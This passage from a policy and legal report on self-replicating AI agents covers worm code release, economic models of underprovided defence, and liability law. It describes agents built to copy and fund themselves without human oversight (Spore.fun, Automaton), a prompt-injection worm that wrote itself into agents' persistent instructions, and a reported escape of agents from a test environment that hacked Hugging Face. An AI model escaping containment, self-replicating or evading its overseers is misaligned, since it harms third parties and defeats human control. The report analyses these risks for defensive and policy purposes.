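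Both choices can be defended because the two teams had different things to release. Air and colleagues mostly combined public parts, whereas the Toronto team had built a specialised harness to make up for the weaknesses of a small model. The harness is probably the part of the worm that a criminal would find hardest to reproduce. However, other researchers can't fully check the results until they get access to it.

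The Toronto team consulted other people about the decision, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, although nobody outside Canada appears to have taken part before publication. But withholding its code can protect the public only while other teams withhold theirs. If five teams built equally capable worms and each had a 16% chance of wrongly publishing the code, there would again be a 58% chance that at least one did. Withholding may still be worthwhile, because even a delay of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. The case for it weakens once someone else has published equivalent code.

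### Agents launched to earn and copy themselves

Some developers launch self-replicating agents on purpose and believe it is worthwhile. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain (2024)* describes a forerunner of these agents, a program that its creators ran on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2022. They wanted to make artificial agents that live for themselves instead of serving as tools for people.

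Marvin Tong and a team at the computing company Phala Network launched Spore.fun on December 25, 2024, putting language-model agents into real markets. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent created a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X, and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. The rules required agents that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, to destroy themselves.

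The original agent had two offspring, and the next three generations contained six, four and one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and finally zero. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had contributed to the trouble by buying new tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers had to change the launch process.

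These agents copied settings rather than model weights, and rented computing power instead of stealing it. Their software ran in protected hardware that even the machine's owner could not inspect or alter. But Hu and Rong found that the developers had a kill switch, and that X could cut off an agent's access to its audience. People traded the tokens with real money, and some probably lost it. Hu and Rong ask who would be responsible for losses caused by copies made by an agent's copies, and warn that the agents could also affect unrelated users of the same blockchain.

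Automaton, an open-source project by a developer who uses the name Sigil, has a similar aim. On Conway Research's *Automaton* page, Sigil describes it as the first AI that can cover its own costs, improve itself and make copies without a human in charge. The agent sets up its own cryptocurrency wallet, switches to cheaper models as its money runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can copy itself by renting a new virtual machine, putting money in the copy's wallet, writing its first instructions and starting it. The page describes this design but doesn't give figures for how many agents have made a profit or copied themselves.

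The project gives every agent three laws. The first forbids harming people or entering other systems without authorisation, and requires the agent to accept its own death rather than do either. An agent can rewrite much of its code but not these laws. However, the project's licence lets anyone modify the software, so someone who downloads it could remove the laws before launching an agent. The agents run on Conway's cloud service and use models such as Claude and GPT, so Conway or the models' providers could cut them off. A modified version that ran an open-weight model on other servers would escape both controls.

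Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly objected to the project on February 19, 2026, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He argued that lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI is bad for the world, and that doing so will raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity as AI grows more powerful. COAI Research's *Position* also criticised the project as a step towards people gradually losing their influence to AI.

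This is the kind of disagreement that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Sigil judged the launch worthwhile, Buterin did not, and Sigil could go ahead without anyone's agreement. Sigil may still have been right, since an agent that covers its own costs and obeys the three laws would harm few third parties, and Spore.fun's population shrank without anyone having to track down its agents. But now that Automaton's code is public, each person who downloads it decides separately which safeguards to keep.

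## Why defence against spreading agents is underprovided

If preventing every release is unrealistic, much depends on how well everyone else can resist the agents that are released. Patches, isolated environments for agents and tools that detect copies would help, but as with a deployer's precautions, much of the benefit goes to others. A university that removes a copy from its server also protects the machines it would have attacked next. Organisations that count only their own gains will therefore tend to invest less in defence than they would collectively prefer.

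### Public goods and free riders

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. In 1959 Richard Musgrave also asked whether a supplier can keep out people who haven't paid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists now usually call something a public good if nobody's use diminishes it and nobody can be kept from using it. National defence is the standard example.

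Defence against replicating agents is only partly a public good. A company that sells a detection tool can refuse to supply anyone who doesn't pay, which makes the tool a "club good", like a film in a cinema. But the company can't limit the benefit to its customers. When customers remove copies of an agent faster, fewer copies are left to attack other people, including those who never bought the tool.

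Suppose two hospitals could commission a tool that costs $150,000 and would be worth $100,000 to each of them. If they split the cost, each comes out $25,000 ahead. If one pays alone, it loses $50,000 while the other gains $100,000. Each hospital does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the tool isn't built. The encyclopedia uses the same figures for a radio station.

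Two hospitals could solve this free-rider problem with a contract, but Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the problem gets worse as a group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces this idea back to David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others. The group that would benefit from stopping a worm numbers in the billions. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) points out that people who stay out of a voluntary security scheme still benefit from its members' safer machines, which limits how much the scheme can collect.

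Olson suggested attaching a private benefit to contributing, as unions do when they offer members cheaper insurance. Antivirus companies do something similar. Customers pay to protect their own machines, and the companies learn to recognise new worms from what they find on those machines.

### How a commons differs

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues apply the public-goods argument to networks of interacting AI agents, where whoever invests in security pays the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. They call this a tragedy of the commons, though that term usually refers to the overuse of a shared resource.

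The term comes from Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, whereas any number of people can install the same software patch. The patch is a public good, which people supply too little of, rather than a commons, which they overuse. The encyclopedia counts the tragedy of the commons as one type of free-rider problem, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' label isn't exactly wrong, but it can suggest the wrong remedy.

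Self-replicating agents create both problems. Copies use up network capacity, as when the pharmacy in the earlier example couldn't take card payments. They also use up the time of the people who remove them, since a response team working on one outbreak can't work on another. Hardin saw pollution as the commons in reverse, because people put something harmful in instead of taking something out. A deployer whose agent scans the internet for open servers does much the same. Hardin also thought that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system, which matters here because one such agent is hardly a nuisance but a million might make a network unusable.

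Hardin thought private ownership could save a pasture, but air and water can't readily be fenced, so he argued that polluters should face laws or taxes. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that managed shared resources without either state control or private ownership. Computers fall between the pasture and the air, because an owner can put a password on a server but can't fence off the network it depends on. Restrictions on deployers would reduce the spread of agents, but somebody would still have to pay for patches and detection tools.

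### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other possibilities, in which only the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or only the largest (the best shot) counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. The city's protection may depend on the wall builders' total effort, on the wall's lowest point if attackers can climb over there, or on the highest wall if there are several and only the highest matters.

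To see how much the rule matters, suppose that spending x million dollars on a defence leaves a failure probability of e^(-x), and that a failure would cost a cloud company $20 million and a hospital $5 million.

If contributions add up, the company will spend ln 20, or about $3.0 million, which leaves a 5% risk. The hospital alone would have stopped at $1.6 million, so it adds nothing. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always supplies everything, and the others free ride. With two parties this does little harm, since the best total for both would be $3.2 million. With a thousand such hospitals, the best total would be $8.5 million, but the company would still spend $3.0 million and no single hospital would have a reason to add to it. The remaining 5% risk would cost the company and the hospitals a combined $251 million in expectation.

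Under the weakest-link rule, the hospital still spends only $1.6 million. The company spends the same, because anything more would be wasted. The risk is then 20%. Both would be better off if the company helped pay for the hospital's precautions.

Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder than usual under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection, because anyone who contributes too little lowers their own protection too. It is worse than usual under the best-shot rule, where the largest contribution sets the level, because people can rely on someone else's effort. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn under each rule, and the results strongly confirmed this pattern.

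The encouraging result about weakest links applies best to groups whose members are alike. Varian shows that if members face different costs of taking care, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very expensive. Deployers of AI agents range from OpenAI to hobbyists, so Varian's result is probably more relevant to them.

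### Matching the remedy to the defence

Restrictions on deployers' agents come closest to the weakest-link rule. Suppose 99 deployers each have a 0.1% chance of a release and one careless deployer has a 50% chance. The overall risk is about 55%, and perfect care by the 99 would only reduce it to 50%. (If all hundred had similar risks, each one's care would help about equally, and their efforts would roughly add up.)

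Patching devices across the internet is closer to a sum. Patching a random quarter of the vulnerable machines would lower the reproduction number used earlier from 1.32 to 0.99, and no particular machine would be decisive. Inside a company whose machines trust one another, a single unpatched machine may let an agent in, so the weakest link matters more there.

A detection tool is a best-shot good, since everyone can copy the best one. The discovery that slowed the WannaCry worm in May 2017 was also a best-shot good. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before spreading. He registered the address for about $10, which stopped most further infections. A second person who made the same discovery would have added nothing. Several different tools may be useful against agents that vary their attacks, and in that case the efforts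 of different defenders partly add up.

| Defence | How efforts combine | What tends to go wrong | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting each deployer's agents | Mostly weakest link | One deployer takes too little care | A minimum standard, with help for those who struggle to meet it |
| Patching devices | Mostly sum | Many owners leave it to others | Subsidies for patching or charges on unpatched devices |
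| Building a detection tool | Mostly best shot | Everyone waits for someone else to build it | Public money for a few capable teams, who give the tool away |

The wrong remedy can waste a lot of money. If a government told a thousand companies to spend $10,000 each on their own detection tools, it might get a thousand poor tools for the $10 million that could have paid for a good one. Some defences need more than one remedy. Writing a patch is a best-shot task, while installing it is a sum task. Releasing the patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited even earlier would not have protected owners who didn't install it.

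Varian reaches a similar conclusion about legal rules. Where efforts add up, the law can impose a fine equal to others' losses on whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone has to take care, including victims who might otherwise rely on compensation. Varian therefore recommends a standard of due care, which also gives everyone a level to aim for. But a standard for individual agents may not be enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system when they interact.

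### Protection that pays only if others have it

Each hospital did better by not paying, whatever the other did. With some defences, though, the best choice depends on what others do. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) studies airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that checks all its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

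Suppose two firms have connected networks, and a harmful agent would cost either of them 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 0.1 chance of suffering this loss from an agent that enters directly, and a 0.2 chance of passing a harmful agent to its neighbour. The second chance can be larger because a machine can pass on an agent that does not damage it. Protection costs 90 and stops direct entry, but not entry through the neighbour's trusted connection. A firm can suffer the loss only once. These are Kunreuther and Heal's figures, except that they set the cost of protection at 95.

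| | Firm B protects itself | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects itself | A: 90, B: 90, total 180 | A: 290, B: 100, total 390 |
| Firm A does not | A: 100, B: 290, total 390 | A: 280, B: 280, total 560 |

If B protects itself, protection saves A 100, which is more than the 90 it costs. If B doesn't, protection saves A only 80, because in a fifth of cases an agent from B would have caused the loss anyway. Each firm therefore protects itself only if it expects the other to. The situation is stable when both firms are protected and when neither is, since neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. The total expected cost is 180 if both are protected and 560 if neither is. If neither is protected, a firm that chose to protect itself would spend 90 to save itself 80 and the other firm 180.

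If protection costs less than 80, each firm would protect itself whatever the other did. Between 80 and 100, each firm would protect itself if it believed the other's promise to do the same. Between 100 and 280, neither firm would protect itself even if the other did, although both would be better off if both did. This is the ordinary free-rider problem, and a promise from the other firm wouldn't solve it.

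Larger networks make the bad outcome harder to escape. A suspect bag can go to only one other airline, but a compromised computer can infect all its neighbours. With k unprotected neighbours, a firm's protection is worth 100 × 0.8^k, which is about 11 when k is ten. Kunreuther and Heal show that this value falls towards zero as the network grows, so hardly any firm will pay for protection if no other firm has it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same externality to derive a theorem about underinvestment in security by financial firms that use AI agents.

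These results depend on protection failing when an attack comes from a trusted neighbour. A patch closes a hole wherever the attack comes from, so it is more like a vaccine. Kunreuther and Heal note that people have less reason to get vaccinated when everyone around them already is. If the firms could buy complete protection for 150, one would pay and the other would free ride. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) finds both patterns in a model of large networks. When protection is weak, nobody invests, and as it improves, some investors drop out and rely on the others. Neither outcome is best for society. Patching one hole is probably weak protection against a worm that works out a new attack for each machine.

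Some defences can be overprovided. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that when an attacker picks the most rewarding target, each defender spends too much on not being that target, because the attack moves to someone else, and too little on combining warning signs from different organisations, which is a public good. Kunreuther and Heal similarly contrast a burglar alarm with a sign outside, which sends burglars next door, with LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it protects other cars too, and its buyers got less than 10% of the total benefit.

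A replicating agent could fit either pattern. If a copy wastes an hour on a well-defended server, it has less time to infect others before someone removes it, so that server's defences help everyone. If copies can recognise such servers in advance and skip them, the defences mostly redirect them to other servers.

### A defence that nobody switched on

The *AgentWorm* study provides some evidence that people leave an available defence switched off. OpenClaw includes an optional sandbox, which runs an agent's commands and file changes in a temporary container and discards them when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the worm could not write itself into an agent's permanent instructions, and its success rate fell from 65% to zero. None of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub in April 2026 had the sandbox switched on. However, only 14 of these files came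 from active deployments, so the true share of active deployments using the sandbox could be as high as 23%. People who publish their settings may also not be typical.

Free riding can't fully explain this, because the sandbox would have protected the owners as well as everyone their agents might infect. Some owners did take other precautions. Of 36 files that users had saved as backups, 29 required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent. Some owners probably didn't know that the sandbox would help, and others may have wanted their agents to make lasting changes, but in both cases the risk fell partly on other people.

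### Companies that protect everyone

Companies and individuals provide plenty of security without being compelled to. Harrison and Hirshleifer began from the observation that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and several large companies have paid for defences that strangers could use. During the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft released a free fix for Windows XP, three years after it had ended support. This fits Varian's model, in which the party with the most to gain relative to its costs supplies the good. Microsoft could write the fix more cheaply than anyone else, and a worm spreading through Windows was bad for its reputation.

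Companies that donate protection may withdraw it when an attack becomes too expensive, as Akamai did in 2016 when it stopped protecting Brian Krebs's website for free. Google's free service for news sites took over, but a less famous victim might not have found a larger company willing to help.

A company also has more reason to protect everyone if it owns or insures everything at risk. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment with seven AI agents in a simulated chemical laboratory, where malicious prompts spreading between agents could cause an explosion. The researchers gave the agents a false memory of having safely refused such a prompt, which raised the share of runs without an explosion from 76.7% to 83.3%. A memory of also warning the other agents raised it to 90%. If the agents belonged to seven firms, each firm would be paying partly to warn the others, whereas a single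 owner would get the whole benefit. Similarly, Kunreuther and Heal expect an insurer that covered every firm to reward clients for protecting one another. Ordinary insurers have less reason to do so, because each pays only for its own clients' losses.

The theory is more worrying where no large company has much to lose. The maker of an off-brand TV box may be impossible to trace, so bad publicity wouldn't hurt it. Developers of open-weight models may care about their reputations, but they can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Vendors also have a stake mainly in their own products, so Microsoft has little reason to fix another company's router.

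### Tipping everyone into the better outcome

Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest tax on unprotected firms that would make protection worthwhile even for a firm whose neighbour has none. In the example with two firms, a tax of just over 10 would be enough. Both firms would then protect themselves, so neither would pay the tax, and their total expected costs would fall by 380. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but the government would have to pay for it.

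A group of firms can sometimes provide the push itself by committing to protection first. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest coalition able to get everyone else to follow is also the cheapest. Suppose there are ten firms, protection costs each of them 60, and an unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of infecting each of the others. A firm will protect itself if at most two others are unprotected, because protection is then worth at least 64, so seven firms must commit before the other three will follow. The first seven then have no reason to leave, because protection is worth 100 to each firm once all ten have it.

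The coalition can be much smaller if firms differ, a case that Heal and Kunreuther also analysed. For example, firms might rarely infect one another directly but all use the same hosting platform, which has a 50% chance of infecting each of them if it is unprotected. Protecting itself is worth 50 to a firm if the platform is unprotected and 100 if the platform is protected. If protection costs 90, each firm will protect itself only if the platform does.

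Tipping works when each firm gains more from protection as others adopt it, a condition that Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, call "increasing differences". With vaccine-like defences, each firm gains less as others adopt them, so early adopters make the rest less willing to pay. If a few large companies patch all their machines, small ones may decide they no longer need to. Governments or vendors would have to keep paying for such defences or require them.

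Changing a default setting can help in both cases, because it makes protection easier for everyone at once. Windows XP originally came with its firewall switched off. In August 2004, a year after the Blaster worm, Microsoft released an update that turned it on, which protected many people who had never heard of a firewall. OpenClaw's developers could likewise turn the sandbox on by default.

Whether people would leave the sandbox on depends on why they keep it off now. Suppose it costs a firm 90, of which 30 is the trouble of finding and configuring it. Turning it on by default would cut the cost to 60, below the 80 at which the firm in the two-firm example protects itself whatever its neighbour does. If setup accounts for only 5 and the other 85 is the value of jobs the agent can no longer do, the firm would keep the sandbox on only if it expected its neighbour to do the same.

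Large actors can also refuse to deal with anyone who lacks protection. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have required its members to screen luggage and to reject transferred bags from airlines that didn't. A hosting company could likewise refuse to run agents that aren't sandboxed. This would pressure businesses that need the host, but not someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

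## Liability after harm has occurred

Better defences reduce the damage a worm does, but victims still bear the cost of what remains. Liability shifts that cost to whoever caused the harm by letting victims claim compensation in court. The prospect of paying compensation can also give deployers a reason to prevent a release.

In the earlier model of care, a release would do $1 billion of harm. A deployer who expected to pay for all of it would spend $4.6 million on precautions, which is the best amount for society. Real deployers can expect to pay much less. Suppose victims identify the deployer half the time, win half of the claims they bring, and recover 40% of their losses when they win. The deployer then expects to pay 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of the harm, so they spend $2.3 million on precautions and leave a 1% risk of a release, ten times the level that is best for society.

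### One owner's claim

The case of the dental practice whose server ended up hosting a copy of the web designer's agent shows where the other 90% might go. If the cleanup and cancelled appointments cost the practice $10,000, it could sue the designer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, it would have to prove that the designer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

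Duty is probably the easiest element for the practice to establish. Courts generally expect people to take reasonable care not to damage a stranger's property, and the agent altered the practice's server. Courts are much less willing to compensate a stranger who has lost only money. The pharmacy couldn't take card payments for an afternoon, but its property wasn't damaged, so its claim would probably fail for lack of a duty.

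An American court might use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula to decide whether the designer breached the duty. Under it, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a sandbox would have taken $100 of the designer's time and removed a 1% chance of $30,000 in damage, the designer should have used it, because the expected saving was $300. In a real case nobody knows the probability, so courts also look at what careful people in the same trade do. Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes careful practice harder to show.

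The practice might not have to explain why the model acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. An agent running on a stranger's server is similar evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show who was careless. The designer's instruction to keep the shop online no matter what would be better evidence against the designer.

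Copying damages the claim most by making causation hard to prove. It makes no difference in principle whether the practice's server hosts the first copy or the fortieth, since neither would exist without the release. But investigators have to trace the attack back through a chain of other victims' servers, repeating their work at each one. If they identify the source of each hop correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a three-hop trace would be right 51% of the time and a four-hop trace 41%. A civil claimant usually has to show that their account is more likely than not, so on these figures a four-hop trace would not be enough without other evidence. The best such evidence might be the agent's own files, since a copied prompt that names the online shop would point to the designer more reliably than a list of network addresses.

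Several people may also have released agents that use the same open-weight model, leaving a victim unable to show whose agent caused the harm. The Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not show which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. A court could divide the damage from self-replicating agents by the number of copies descended from each release, but nobody keeps records of those copies as manufacturers do of sales.

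The law also limits responsibility to foreseeable kinds of harm, and a deliberate act by somebody else can end the designer's responsibility. If a criminal captures a copy of the designer's agent and tells it to demand ransoms, a court may decide that the criminal alone is responsible for the resulting harm. When a copy continues its original task, nobody has made a new choice, so the designer can't use the copying itself as an excuse.

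The practice would recover less because of its own carelessness. If the court found it 40% at fault for not changing the password, the award would fall from $10,000 to $6,000, and courts in a few American states would award nothing. The retired teacher who paid a false invoice could also sue the practice, since the email came from its server.

The owner of a TV box might lose $6.60 worth of electricity and would not sue alone over that amount. Two million owners would together lose $13.2 million, enough for a law firm to bring a class action if there were a known defendant who could pay.

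### Whom the owner could sue

Under negligence, a deployer who takes reasonable care owes no damages, even if the agent escapes. This can lead people to run too many agents. In the model, a deployer who spends $4.6 million on care still leaves $1 million of expected harm. If the agent earns $5 million, the deployer would gain $0.4 million by running it, but society would lose $0.6 million. Under strict liability, the deployer would have to pay for the harm regardless of care, so it would expect to lose $0.6 million itself and would leave the agent switched off.

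Strict liability can also discourage too much. Suppose an agent creates $10 million of value, of which its deployer receives $2 million, and does $5 million of expected harm. A deployer who had to pay for all the harm would switch it off, although it does more good than harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, counts such benefits to others among the few respects in which AI presents tort law with a distinct challenge. (Tort law is the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract, including negligence.)

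Under product liability law, an injured stranger can sue a business that supplied a defective product, just as a customer can. American courts hold a manufacturer strictly liable when an item departs from its intended design. If the design itself was unsafe, the claimant usually has to show that a safer one was reasonable, which makes the test closer to negligence. A TV box that accepts connections without a login would be a good candidate for a design claim, because requiring a login is cheap.

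Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the modern American rule, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and isn't in common use. Blasting is a standard example. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that the rule suits advanced AI because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

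Much of this disagreement goes away if courts apply the test to particular activities. Releasing a self-replicating agent on the internet fits the rule well. Studying one on a disconnected network fits less well because reasonable care removes most of the risk, as does running an ordinary assistant because that is already common. The requirement of physical harm would also exclude many victims. It would cover an injured hospital patient but might not cover someone whose server the agent slowed down.

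The rules would reach the possible defendants roughly as follows.

| Defendant | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Yes, if careless in containing the agent | Only if the deployer also supplied the agent as a business | Plausible for a deliberate release, doubtful for ordinary agents |
| Developer of open weights | Possible, but a stranger's misuse may break the chain of causation | Possible if publication was commercial and the model was defective | Unlikely, since someone else ran the agent |
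| Maker of the insecure device | Possible, especially after warnings about the flaw | Often the strongest claim | No |
| Network operator | Rarely, unless it ignored a specific warning | Unlikely | No |

The owner of an infected device could also sue its maker, which had nothing to do with the agent but can be identified without tracing the worm. American federal hacking law lets some victims sue an intruder, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, but it doesn't allow claims for negligent design of hardware or software. The owner would have to rely on state law instead.

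### Morris and the meaning of "intentionally"

Criminal law can punish a person who has no money to pay victims, but guilt usually depends on what that person intended. Robert Morris said he had not meant his 1988 worm to stop anyone from using a computer. At the time, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the damage as well as the access.

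In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to get into the computers, not that he meant to cause damage. The 1984 version of the federal computer fraud law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. The court reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect people who get into someone else's files by mistake, whereas Morris had built a program to break in.

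Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his permitted access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, because he had designed the worm to spread to machines where he had no account. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer who has permission to run an agent on one company's network and sends it into others.

The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine, and the cost of his supervision. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000, so the fine would not have covered the worst-hit site's costs even if it had gone to the victims.

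Congress has since divided the offence by state of mind, as the statute reprinted in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* shows. For a first offence, someone who deliberately causes damage faces up to ten years in prison. Someone who breaks into a computer faces up to five years if they cause damage recklessly, and up to one year if they cause it without being reckless. All three offences still require a deliberate act, either sending the harmful program or entering the machine. Morris's excuse therefore remains weak, but a deployer whose agent escapes from a test has a much better one, because they never meant to enter anybody's computer.

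British law may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and applies less clearly to someone who was only negligent or reckless in designing or containing an agent.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

The Hugging Face incident made this gap a practical problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model library, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. On November 16, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI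 change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

A public nuisance claim fits spreading harm better than individual claims do, because a state can sue on everyone's behalf without tracing each person's loss. California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak defence if this were a negligence claim. In 1932 Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios even though few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

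As of early December, no court appears to have decided who pays when an agent hacks a stranger. In September, when OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, Anthropic described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Lopez observes that California could sue because it knew whose agents they were (2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). An agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid with its own cryptocurrency might have no identifiable owner. Lopez, who founded an institute for AI rights, says nobody has yet documented such an agent.

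Two American bills would change the rules for cases with a known defendant. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced in October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. The tests differ, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if they know that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards in place and knows, or should know, that its agent can hack.

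The other is the CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, which would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they take an AI developer to court (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). By that account, the bill would be stricter with developers than with careless deployers. The web designer in the example didn't know that the agent would break into anything, so the test for operators would not cover them.

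### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. One of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

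Member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Until national law implements the Directive, victims generally can't enforce it against a private company.

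The Directive makes several parts of the practice's claim easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but in most cases the right to compensation expires after ten years.

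The rules for device makers are stricter. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party, such as someone who released a worm, also contributed to the damage. It can be liable for failing to supply security updates while the product is under its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer, the manufacturer's EU representative or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the goods. A seller who can't name anyone in the supply chain within a month becomes liable too. This may be the Directive's most useful provision for off-brand TV boxes, whose makers are often hard to find, although boxes already on the market stay under the old rules.

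Yet the dental practice would probably recover nothing. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, such as a company's patient records. A family could claim for photographs that a copy deleted. The teacher's lost money would probably not count, because the Directive covers injury and damage to property or data. The practice and the teacher would have to use national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

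The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a modified model would usually be exempt. A company that gives away model weights to attract paying customers probably would not, because the Directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes a similar rule in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where any commercial activity ends the exemption, and says that such liability worries open-source developers, who often work as volunteers and offer no warranty. Even a commercial developer could argue that its model was safe when published and that whoever trained away its refusals created the defect.

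The EU's Product Liability Directive may not cover an agent that escapes during testing, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest in such rules to incidents with agents, including some during testing.

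Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that covers testing and development, and compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. But the AI Act mainly sets requirements for companies to meet before harm occurs, so it doesn't by itself compensate a stranger whose server an agent has damaged.

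### Kolt and Herbosch on adapting existing law

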